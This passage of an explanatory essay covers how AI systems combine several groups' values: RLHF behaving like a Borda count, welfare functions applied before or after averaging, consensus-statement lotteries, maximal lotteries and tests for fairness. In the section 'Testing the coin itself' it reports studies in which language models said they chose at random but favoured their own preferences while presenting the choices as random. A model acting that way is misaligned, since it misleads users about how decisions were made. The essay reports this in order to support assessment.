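When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to maximise its average reward over prompts and responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

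### Where developers combine people's values

The standard method pools all raters' comparisons and fits one reward model. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this treats disagreement between raters as noise. Developers can instead train a reward model for each group and average the scores, or keep them separate and apply a welfare function to them.

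| Method | What the language model maximises | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the raters' labels | Average of one pooled reward | Combining first, by a rule nobody chose explicitly |
| Average the groups' reward models | Average of a weighted sum | Makes no difference |
| Apply W to the groups' rewards for each response | E[W(r)] | Combining first |
| Apply W to each group's expected reward | W(E[r]) | Averaging first |

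Averaging raters' rewards can rank answers differently from training one reward model on their pooled labels. Suppose 40% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 4 units of reward, and the other 60% prefer B by 2. The average reward is higher for A, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. But the first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second group 12% of the time, so A wins only 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 12% ≈ 46% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels scores B higher. The labels barely reflect the first group's stronger preference, because doubling a preference from 2 units to 4 raises the probability that a rater chooses the preferred answer only from 88% to 98%.

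Pooling labels also means that standard RLHF ranks responses by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, according to a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Suppose two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people like blue best.

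To test this, Maura-Rivero and colleagues generated 2,048 comparisons from such a population and trained a small language model to name a colour. The model output red almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it output blue. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, had reversed the choice between red and blue.

Once developers have pooled ratings into a single reward, they can no longer choose whether to aggregate stakeholders' values before or after averaging over uncertain outcomes. A welfare function takes a list of utilities as input, but the pooled reward is one number. An average score of 5 could come from two groups' scores of (5, 5) or (9, 1). Applying a logarithm to the average would make the system more cautious about low averages, but it would not make the system favour (5, 5) over (9, 1). To keep the choice open, developers have to record which group each rater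 belongs to.

### The scale of a learned reward

Separate reward models still need a common scale. Comparisons measure only differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every response's score for one prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. The shift doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, but it can change which has the highest minimum or product. A designer who averages first has to set one zero point for each group's overall average, while one who combines at every prompt has to set one for every group on every prompt.

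The unit of reward is also uncertain. The formula above gives larger differences in reward to a group whose raters choose more consistently, whether or not its members care more about the answers.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing different people's units of value. It uses only each person's ranking of whole policies by expected return, so averaging over outcomes comes before aggregating across people. A policy's score for Ada is the proportion of all possible policies that she ranks below it, measured by volume in the space of visit frequencies.

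In the example with three actions, Ada and Ben each prefer the fair coin to 60% of all possible mixtures, and prefer *share* to 37.5% of them. Adding these fractions for both people extends the Borda count to policies, and gives the coin a score of 1.2, *favour Ada* 1 and *share* 0.75. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a rule that lets any x% of the people veto x% of the policies.

### Prompts as a source of chance

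A language model that always gives the same response to the same prompt still produces a lottery over outcomes, because the next prompt is uncertain. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and two groups score the responses. Policy X pleases the first group on one prompt and the second group on the other, while policy Y partly satisfies both groups on both prompts. Policy Z flips a coin on each prompt to choose which group to please.

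| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Minimum of overall averages | Minimum for each prompt, then average | Minimum for each response, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Y | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| Z | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | **0.5** | **0.5** | 0 |

X scores 0.5 if the average over outcomes is taken first and 0 if stakeholder values are combined first. Y scores 0.4 either way, so the order determines which ranks higher. The middle method averages over random responses but not over prompts, so it accepts Z and rejects X. A designer therefore has to specify which sources of randomness, such as prompts or responses, each average covers.

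Averaging over prompts raises the same difficulty as the clinic that sees new patients every day. If each user sends only one prompt, nobody receives X's average of 0.5.

### Training one model for several groups

*Multi-party RLHF* records which group made each comparison, learns a reward for each group, and trains a single policy on a welfare function of those rewards, usually the sum, Nash welfare or the minimum. *Max-min RLHF* maximises the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, so it averages over outcomes before aggregating across groups and prefers X to Y.

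"Nash welfare" can mean either the product of expected rewards or the expected product of rewards, so an assessor has to check whether the expectation is inside or outside the product. The product of expected rewards is higher for X (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) than for Y (0.16), but the expected product for each prompt is higher for Y (0.16) than for X (0).

Learning a separate reward for each group takes more data than training on pooled labels, because each group's reward has to be accurate. It takes less data if the groups' rewards depend on a few common factors, such as how cautious or detailed a response is. Everyone's comparisons can then be used to estimate the factors, and each group's own comparisons to estimate how much weight it gives them. The error in a group's reward typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per group, so halving the error takes four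 times as many comparisons.

The algorithm can guarantee a limit on its loss by subtracting a margin of error from each group's estimated reward before applying W, then choosing the policy with the highest score. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth and the best policy's true minimum is m. That policy's estimated minimum is at least m − ε, so its score after subtracting ε is at least m − 2ε. The chosen policy scores at least as high, and its true minimum is at least its score, so the algorithm loses at most 2ε. With an error below 0.05, for example, it is certain to choose X over Y when averaging first.

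The same limit applies to the average reward, and hence to the sum divided by the number of groups. For the product of k rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2kε. If the margins differ between policies, the limit depends only on the best policy's margin. The comparisons therefore have to cover the responses that the best policy would give. Missing comparisons for other responses mainly lead the algorithm to avoid those responses.

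These guarantees hold for whichever objective the designer chooses, so they aren't a reason to prefer either order. Training on small batches of prompts can make an averaging-first objective behave like a combining-first one because of the sampling bias described earlier. For example, with one prompt per batch, X's estimated minimum is always 0.

### Consensus statements in both orders

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) uses each order for a different purpose. Several people write their opinions on an issue, and a language model must write a statement for the whole group. To estimate how much each person would like a statement, Blair and Larson prompt a language model with that person's opinion and calculate the probability that it would produce the statement. This is the product of the probabilities of the statement's *tokens*,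 which are words or pieces of words.

They illustrate the method with two people discussing the future of energy.

| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first method chooses a lottery over statements that maximises the product of people's expected utilities, so it averages over outcomes before combining people's utilities. The second chooses the single statement with the highest minimum utility across people. Here both select the diverse portfolio, which each person likes best. If that statement were unavailable, the first method would choose "prioritising solar" with probability 31% and "go nuclear" with probability 69%, while the second would always choose "go nuclear".

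### The ex ante core

Blair and Larson prove that their lottery is in the *ex ante core*, which means that no group of people could do better with its proportional share of the probability. A group of s people out of n can distribute s/n of the probability among any statements, and the remaining probability contributes no utility. The group *blocks* a lottery if some such distribution would give every member at least as much expected utility as the lottery does, and at least one member more.

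Ada, for instance, blocks *share*. If she puts her half of the probability on *favour Ada*, she gets 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which is more than the 4 she gets from *share*. Nobody blocks the fair coin, which gives Ada and Ben an expected 5 each. Alone, each can get only 4.5, and together they can't raise one person's expected value without lowering the other's. The core therefore supports the fair coin, as does averaging each person's value over the outcomes first and then taking the product.

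This agreement holds in general. Let Uᵢ be person i's expected utility under the lottery that maximises the product, and Vᵢ their expected utility under any other lottery. Shifting a little probability to the other lottery changes the sum of logarithms at the rate Σᵢ Vᵢ/Uᵢ − n. This rate can't be positive at the maximum, so the ratios Vᵢ/Uᵢ add up to at most n. If a group of s people could block the first lottery, each member's ratio would be at least n/s, and at least one would be higher. The ratios would then add up to more than n, so no group can block it.

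To produce the lottery, the system lists the possible statements, calculates the best probabilities for them, and writes a statement one token at a time. It chooses each token with a probability equal to the lottery's total probability for statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by its total probability for all statements that begin with the text so far.

Blair and Larson tested the result in a simulation with 81 possible statements. They calculated the largest factor by which some group could multiply all its members' expected utilities using only its share of the probability. For their lottery, the factor stayed at 1 however polarised the simulated people were. It grew with polarisation for a random choice among all statements, and became very large for a policy that always chose the statement with the highest total utility.

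There are too many real statements to list. Blair and Larson reduce the number by choosing blocks of tokens instead of single tokens, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. If the reduction removes a statement that everyone likes, the best remaining lottery can be arbitrarily worse.

### Finding a statement for the worst-off person

When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson look for the one with the highest minimum log-probability. This corresponds to combining values before averaging over outcomes, which never gains from randomising. But comparing this statement with the lottery doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the two also use different welfare functions and different utility scales (log-probabilities for the statement and probabilities for the lottery).

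Two methods were tested for searching for the statement as the model writes it. *Beam search* keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step, and *finite lookahead* examines possible continuations a few tokens ahead before choosing the next token. Success was measured by the highest *perplexity* among the participants. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a lower number means the statement fits a person's opinion better.

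On three issues from an earlier study, beam search averaged 2.87, lookahead 4.18, and choosing the best of four ordinary samples 6.35. The Habermas Machine drafts statements and revises them using participants' critiques and votes. A version using the same language model as the other methods scored 9.67. The original system's statements scored 15.69, perhaps partly because a different model wrote them.

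These results favour methods that search directly for low perplexity. In an earlier version with the same title, Blair and Larson (2025) report tests on five issues that also used other measures. The language model Gemma wrote the statements, Gemma and Llama scored them, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column gives each method's worst rank across participants, averaged over the tests. Lower numbers are better throughout.

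| Method | Highest perplexity, Gemma | Highest perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 samples | **7.43** | **7.58** | **3.33** |
| Best of 10 samples | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 samples | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Taking the best of 50 samples performed best on every measure. Beam search came second when Gemma scored the statements, but fell behind even the best of five samples when Llama scored them. Some of beam search's apparent advantage therefore comes from using the same model to guide the search and judge the result. A designer with enough computing time could start with the simpler method, sampling many statements and choosing the one with the highest minimum score.

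More fundamentally, these probabilities may not measure what people want. Blair and Larson compared them with ratings from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The probabilities predicted the ratings better when the model was given more of a person's opinion, but the correlation remained fairly low even with the full text. The proof about the core therefore applies to the models' estimates, and real participants might still have reason to block the lottery. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

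### Maximal lotteries

Another way to randomise answers uses only people's choices between pairs of answers. The *margin* of one answer over another is the proportion of people who prefer it minus the proportion who prefer the other. A *maximal lottery* is a lottery whose expected margin is never negative against any other answer or lottery. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, it gets all the probability.

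Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates maximal lotteries. It trains a policy to produce responses that people prefer to those of the strongest possible opposing policy. "Nash" here refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. In the five-person colour experiment, this kind of training led the model to answer blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

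They also tested a case with three people whose majority preferences form a cycle. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red. The maximal-lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

A maximal lottery randomises because majorities conflict, rather than because each person deserves a chance of getting their favourite. The expected margin is an average of individual preferences, so averaging over people first or over random answers first gives the same result. If three of five people prefer blue and two prefer red, a maximal lottery always chooses blue. If each person values their favourite colour at 1 and the other at 0, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare chooses blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

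Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* how a maximal lottery can fail a subgroup. They study lotteries over language models on public leaderboards, where users vote between two models' responses. In one example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, by 80% to 20% in each comparison. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%.

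If English speakers are in the majority, model 1 beats both other models in the pooled votes and gets all the probability. But among Spanish speakers, it wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3. Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximises the lowest expected win rate across all groups and opponents. In its most cautious form, it chooses model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. Its win rate is then at least 40% against every opponent in both groups. The robust lottery averages over the random choice of model before it aggregates across groups by taking the minimum.

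Khalaf and colleagues grouped votes on the LMArena leaderboard by the language of the prompt. The pooled maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery split the probability among four models and raised the worst-off group's win rate, with a modest loss for the groups that had been doing best. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen groups ranked the models in opposite order 42% to 47% of the time.

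### Is a random answer a fair chance?

A lottery over consensus statements resembles Diamond's example. The group adopts one statement, so not everyone can have their favourite, but the draw gives each participant a real chance of getting theirs. A chatbot that answers users separately usually doesn't face this conflict, because giving Ada the answer she prefers doesn't stop Ben from getting his. If the system can find out what each of them wants, it has no reason to choose between their preferences by lottery.

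A system that can't tell users apart may still have to randomise or compromise. Suppose it gives a stranger either Ada's preferred answer or Ben's, with equal probability. Someone who shares Ada's tastes then has an expected value of 5, compared with 4 from a compromise answer. But a user who asks once and gets the wrong answer receives only 1. The fair chance this user had is a reasonable defence of randomising when the answers differ in style, but a weak one when they are advice about an illness and one of them is harmful.

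The system also has to draw from the lottery when it answers. Developers often set a language model to choose the most likely token every time, which makes its answers more predictable. In the energy example without the diverse portfolio, the system would then always answer "go nuclear" instead of 69% of the time. The solar supporter would get 0.20 and could block this result, since putting half of the probability on "prioritising solar" would give them 0.5 × 0.49 ≈ 0.25. A lottery that is in the core during training can therefore fall outside it if someone changes a setting at deployment.

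Letting users ask again also changes the lottery. If the system names each of three colours a third of the time, a user who keeps asking until their favourite appears needs three attempts on average. This is harmless for private answers, though showing all three colours at once would be simpler. For a shared statement, the group has to agree in advance to accept the first draw. The group can also limit the damage from an unlucky draw by admitting only statements that every participant finds tolerable, as in best-of-both-worlds fairness.

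## Checking which order a finished system follows

An assessor needs the designer's objective as a formula, with the exact welfare function W, the zero point of each utility scale and the length of one outcome. A label such as SER (scalarised expected returns) isn't enough, because it can be wrong. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) classifies the 2022 paper *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* as SER. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three authors and one more, correctly describes the 2022 paper as using the opposite order.

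### Recording and scoring every run

The assessor runs the system with the software, settings and source of random numbers that it will use in public, and records each stakeholder's utility in every run, because averages across runs can hide inequality within each run. For example, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019), an early proposal to average first across stakeholders, describes a traffic-light controller trained for a junction with eight lanes. Compared with a standard controller, it raised the average wait from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps but spread waiting more evenly across the lanes. Average waits can't show whether the lanes fared equally in each run or took turns at waiting longest.

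Suppose the assessor records 100 runs, of which 54 give Ada and Ben (9, 1) and 46 give them (1, 9). Ada's mean is 5.32 and Ben's is 4.68. If their values are combined by summing logarithms, the averaging-first score is ln 5.32 + ln 4.68 ≈ 3.21. Every run scores ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the combining-first score is also 2.20.

The assessor can find the error ranges with a *bootstrap*, which means drawing 100 runs at random from the record, allowing repeats, recomputing both scores, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of each score's results form its range. Ada's and Ben's utilities from the same run have to stay together, because shuffling them separately would hide whether they win at the same time. Each score should use all the runs at once, since averaging over small batches brings back the sampling bias found in training. Here the averaging-first range is about 3.17 to 3.22,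 and the combining-first score doesn't vary.

If W is concave, the combining-first score cannot exceed the averaging-first score on the same record. If it does, the assessor has made an error or used two different scales.

### Comparing the system with the best alternatives

For the same reason, a higher averaging-first score doesn't show that the system averages first. The assessor has to compare each score with the best score any available policy could achieve under the same order. For Ada and Ben, the best scores are 3.22 when averaging first and 2.77 when combining first.

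| What the system does | Shortfall, averaging first | Shortfall, combining first |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin | 0 | 0.58 |
| Always shares | 0.45 | 0 |
| Always favours Ada | 1.02 | 0.58 |

The system with 54 wins for Ada falls short by about 0.004 under averaging first and 0.58 under combining first, so its behaviour fits averaging first. A system that always favours Ada follows neither order.

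In a realistic setting, nobody knows the best possible score. The assessor can train reference policies for each order and use the best score found instead, but the true shortfall may be larger than the measured one. Kim and colleagues published a comparison of this kind for their simulated taxi.

| Policy trained for | Combining-first score | Averaging-first score |
|---|---|---|
| Combining first | **1.197** | 1.130 |
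| Compromise, α = ½ | 0.193 | 1.748 |
| Averaging first | 0.110 | **1.804** |

In the top row, the combining-first score is higher than the averaging-first score, so the columns must use different scales, and scores can only be compared within a column. The compromise policy's averaging-first score is only 0.06 below the best. An assessor without the policy's documents could easily mistake it for a slightly undertrained averaging-first policy, which is one reason to test specific choices as well.

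### Two behavioural probes

The *sure-thing probe* has the system choose between a fair coin flip that gives (9, 1) or (1, 9) and a certain (4, 4). The *correlation probe* has it choose between two fair coins that give each person the same odds, except that the second adds 0.1 to every payoff. The shared coin gives (9, 9) or (1, 1), and the opposed coin gives (9.1, 1.1) or (1.1, 9.1). Without the extra 0.1, many rules would be indifferent between the coins, and a single choice can't reveal indifference.

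Both probes have to start with Ada and Ben equally well off, and the outcome has to end after the choice. A system that expects to make three such choices within one outcome may flip the coin even if it combines stakeholder values, using logarithms, before averaging over outcomes.

A third choice, the panel's question about the value of a fair chance, serves as a control. The options are (9, 1) for certain or a fair coin flip between (8.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 8.9).

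| Rule | Sure-thing probe | Correlation probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Coin | Opposed | Certain |
| Averaging first, with logarithms, geometric mean or minimum | Coin | Opposed | Coin |
| Combining first, sum of logarithms | (4, 4) | Opposed | Certain |
| Combining first, geometric mean or minimum | (4, 4) | Shared | Certain |
| Mixture, geometric mean, weight on chances 0.1 to 0.45 | (4, 4) | Shared | Coin |
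| Mixture, geometric mean, weight on chances 0.55 to 0.9 | Coin | Shared | Coin |

A system that takes the coin could be adding up utilities or averaging first with a symmetric W, while one that takes the certain (4, 4) is doing neither. The correlation probe can't distinguish averaging first from any rule that adds up a separate term for each person, including the sum of logarithms. A system that chooses the shared coin gives some weight to results within each outcome, but the choice doesn't show how much. The control distinguishes the plain sum from averaging first, and pure combining first from a mixture.

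A system that combines first with a weak penalty for inequality, such as α = 0.3, still gives the same three answers as the plain sum. The assessor can tell them apart by raising the certain amount in the sure-thing probe until the system stops choosing the coin. The plain sum switches at 5 each, and the rule with α = 0.3 switches at about 4.4.

A policy trained on taxi routes can't process questions about Ada and Ben, so the assessor has to build equivalent choices from situations the policy already handles. An odd choice in an unfamiliar situation may only show that training didn't cover that situation.

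### Testing the coin itself

When a language model says it will choose at random, the assessor should check whether its choices are random. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to break ties by choosing randomly between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. The models mostly presented these choices as random. The choices stayed biased even when the models had a tool that reported the time, which they could have used to choose randomly.

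Two papers from 2026 report similar failures. *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, which tests models for social bias, found that two models' supposedly random answers favoured a particular target 65% to 98% of the time, depending on the test. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that several models simulating a coin toss gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language but nearly always gave the same answer in another.

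The assessor should count results separately for each language, wording and order of the names, because a system that always picks Ada in English and Ben in French can look fair in the pooled count. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives one side or the other 61 or more wins only about 3.5% of the time. The simplest fix is for ordinary software to make the draw, record it and pass the result to the model.

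### Stated in one order, trained in the other

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* contains a clear example of this mismatch. Its method adjusts a trained policy while it runs. A second network scores each action for fairness, and the system shifts probability towards higher-scoring actions. The paper argues that fairness requires maximising the welfare of expected returns, W(E[R]), and states its objective in that form.

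The fairness network's reward at each step, however, is the change in W of the accrued returns, as in the combining-first method of Kim and colleagues, so the average total over a run is E[W(R)] minus a constant. The paper proves this in its theorem, then concludes that maximising this average is equivalent to maximising W(E[R]), but no step in the proof supports that conclusion.

The case of Ada and Ben is a counterexample. The paper's W gives more weight to worse-off stakeholders, as does the function (3 × lower utility + higher utility)/4. With this function, the stated objective favors the coin, which scores 5 to *share*'s 4, while the trained objective favors *share*, because the coin's score falls to 3 and *share* still scores 4. For this W, the two objectives agree if the stakeholders have the same order from worst off to best off in every run, but the paper doesn't assume that.

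The experiments apply W to average returns over 100 runs, so they measure what the paper set out to improve. The adjusted policies generally score higher on this measure than the policies they started from. This is unsurprising because W is concave, so raising the quantity used in training also raises a lower bound on the stated objective. But the training penalises policies like the coin, which may be the best ones by the paper's own standard.

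Siddique and colleagues print an update rule with a similar problem. They show that randomising can increase the welfare of expected returns, but their rule for randomised policies multiplies each action's expected returns by its probability, applies W, and then adds up the results. This W scales in proportion to the returns, so the sum is the probability-weighted average of W over actions. The coin again scores 3 instead of 5, so the rule shows no benefit from randomising.

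Code can also fail to implement a correct formula. In *[Re] FairDICE*, Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate a method that gives each recorded action a weight and trains a policy to imitate the actions with higher weights. In continuous control tasks, the code multiplied each action's term by every weight instead of only its own. If two actions had weights of 1.5 and 0.5, both ended up with 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. As a result, the policy copied the data, and the fairness objective had no effect on it.

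The original researchers missed the error, which they later confirmed, because the resulting policies looked valid. One symptom was that performance hardly changed when they varied the method's settings. An assessor can check for this error by having the designer retrain with a plain sum in place of W, in a test case where the two should lead to different choices. If the policy stays the same, W probably isn't affecting training.

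### A lottery deployed without its randomness

Many systems choose actions at random during training but always take the most probable action once in use. The procedure in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* allows either. Suppose a trained policy favours Ada with probability 51% and Ben with 49%. Choosing at random with those probabilities gives them nearly equal chances, while always taking the most probable action favours Ada every time.

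With the sum of logarithms, this change lowers the averaging-first score from 3.22 to 2.20, below the 2.77 from sharing. A designer who can't deploy a randomised policy should therefore rule out randomised policies during training, and would then choose *share*. Combining first doesn't have this problem if the designer has trained a deterministic policy.

The assessor should submit the same case to the deployed system repeatedly, restarting it between runs. If the system chose the winner by a fair coin flip, the chance of getting the same winner in all ten of ten runs would be only 2 in 1,024.

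Testing many different cases once each can miss the problem. A system might accept exactly half of all applicants by applying a fixed calculation to their details, although no applicant had a real chance of the other answer. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier method for replacing randomised classifiers with deterministic ones. The method preserved the overall results but typically gave similar people very different predictions. The assessor should therefore also submit pairs of nearly identical cases.

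### Draws that the system uses again

A system can hold a fair draw once and then keep using its result. This can happen if the software restarts from the same random seed, or if it gives each person a lottery number at registration and ranks everyone by that number from then on.

Suppose a quarter of applicants can succeed in each of five rounds. About 24% of applicants (0.75⁵) lose all five if the system makes a fresh draw each time, compared with 75% if it reuses the first draw. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, call the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects the *systemic exclusion rate*. Their abbreviation, SER, is unrelated to the SER that stands for scalarised expected returns. The assessor can calculate this rate across rounds and compare it with 24%, since some people will lose every round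 by luck even with fresh draws.

Separate organisations can make correlated decisions. If several employers buy the same hiring software, one low score can shut an applicant out of all of them. An assessor who examines each employer alone would miss this.

Averaging first does not, by itself, give a reason to object to reusing a coin flip. If the system chooses between Ada and Ben on two days and their utilities add up across the days, each can expect 10 whether it uses one flip or two. Combining first with the sum of logarithms gives 3.58 (ln 36) for the reused flip and 4.09 for two separate flips. A designer who objects to the same people losing every time therefore cares about results as well as chances, and the stated objective should include both. Even a designer who averages first has to disclose the reuse, because whoever loses on the first day has no chance of winning on the second.

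### A lottery that can show both chances and results

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy question, are a documented example. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the usual selection procedure. Organisers invite a large random sample of people, those willing to take part form a pool, and an algorithm draws a panel from the pool. The panel must meet quotas, such as exactly 50 women among 100 members. Widely used algorithms make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, so they combine a goal for the chances before the draw with limits on the panel drawn.

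Giving everyone exactly the same chance of selection is usually impossible because the pool differs from the population, so *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) measures equality by the lowest and highest selection probabilities. An assessor needs both because, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports, a rule that raises the lowest chances can let someone guarantee their selection by lying about their characteristics, while a rule that only limits the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance of selection.

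Even a full list of individual chances doesn't show who will be chosen together. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cara and Dev volunteer for a panel that needs one woman and one man. Organisers could flip one coin to choose either Ada and Ben or Cara and Dev, or they could flip one coin to choose the woman and another to choose the man. Everyone has a 50% chance either way, and both methods meet the quota. But with the single coin, Ada and Ben serve together or not at all.

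de Azevedo and Gölz find that standard algorithms can create such links because they draw from only a few possible panels. Their alternative spreads the probability as widely as possible. With no other constraint, it gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, and it could do this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. A second version also keeps individual chances close to chosen targets. They also show how to carry out the selection as a physical lottery, so that onlookers can see the chances for themselves.

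For an assembly, the assessor can ask organisers to publish each volunteer's chance of being selected and a list of the possible panels with their probabilities before the draw, with names removed, and to record which panel was drawn afterwards. The list matters most because anyone can use it to work out the individual chances, check the quotas and see which volunteers can only be chosen together.
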